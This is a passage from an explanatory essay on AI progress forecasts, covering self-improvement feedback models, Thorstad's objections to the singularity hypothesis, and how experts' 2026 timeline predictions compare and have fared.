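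All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because the same few people guessed the parameters for every method, and the project's Eli Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters. The forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, without government intervention or a voluntary pause.

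The forecast dates have moved a lot within a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

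Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

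If the estimate is right, it is good evidence that the feedback is strong, but not that it is self-sustaining. In the simple model above, a product of only 0.41 would eventually speed up progress 1.7-fold. The 2027 forecast therefore also depends on the feedback getting stronger as models improve.

Feedback models are the modern form of Kurzweil's argument. Unlike his equations, they include diminishing returns, so they can also predict a slowdown. Models with bottlenecks are compatible with the realist view, and the disagreement is then about the size of r, u and s.

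### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth these models can produce is implausible. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five objections:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
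3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm is only ten times faster.
4. Physical resources are limited. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build.
5. Exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction.

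Thorstad also examines two philosophers' arguments for the claim. David Chalmers holds that more intelligent systems will always be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the same proportion will hold after many rounds of improvement.

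In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further progress. If effort is proportional to I and difficulty is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I². He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that chips improved under roughly constant effort. But chipmakers needed ever more research to maintain that pace, which suggests that difficulty increased.

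This is a strong objection to Bostrom's use of the evidence, but a weaker one to newer models, which already account for research getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues agree that ideas become harder to find, and ask whether AI adds research effort fast enough to compensate. Thorstad answers that the difficulty is inherent in the problem, so it remains whoever does the research. That is true, but it doesn't determine how much more research AI can supply.

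The fifth objection applies to Epoch's index but not to METR's time horizon. Which scale is right does not matter for self-improvement, because whether progress accelerates depends only on how much additional research each gain in capability makes possible.

It is still unclear whether bottlenecks would stop an acceleration. In their note, the two METR researchers list data, compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. They give little reason to rule out an AI that automates the work of today's researchers, which would require much less growth.

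### What do experts expect, and how have they done?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they predict different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can a Prediction of AGI in 2027 Be Graded?"; Lee, 2026) compares several of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10-percent expert in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

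| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May | AI that could build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
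| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AGI, demanding definition | Median 2050 |

The institute's median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it excludes the possibility that AGI arrives later or never. The forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be right if coding is much easier to automate than most other work.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone may expect rapid gains in scores and still expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and fitting a curve to the scores cannot settle that disagreement.

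Past forecasts have erred in both directions. According to Epoch, forecasters as a group overestimated progress for 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found mostly underestimates. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which he had described as a continuation of the trend, were also too low.

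The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Its August 2026 self-assessment estimated that real progress had run at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions for the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

These scores cover only a year or two, and many of the forecasts concern the same few companies and benchmarks, so they can't show which method is best. Optimistic and cautious forecasts have both been wrong recently, and extending the older, slower trend through 2026 would have given forecasts that were too low. Nobody can yet score the most important forecasts, because they depend on feedback or limits that barely appear in the data so far.
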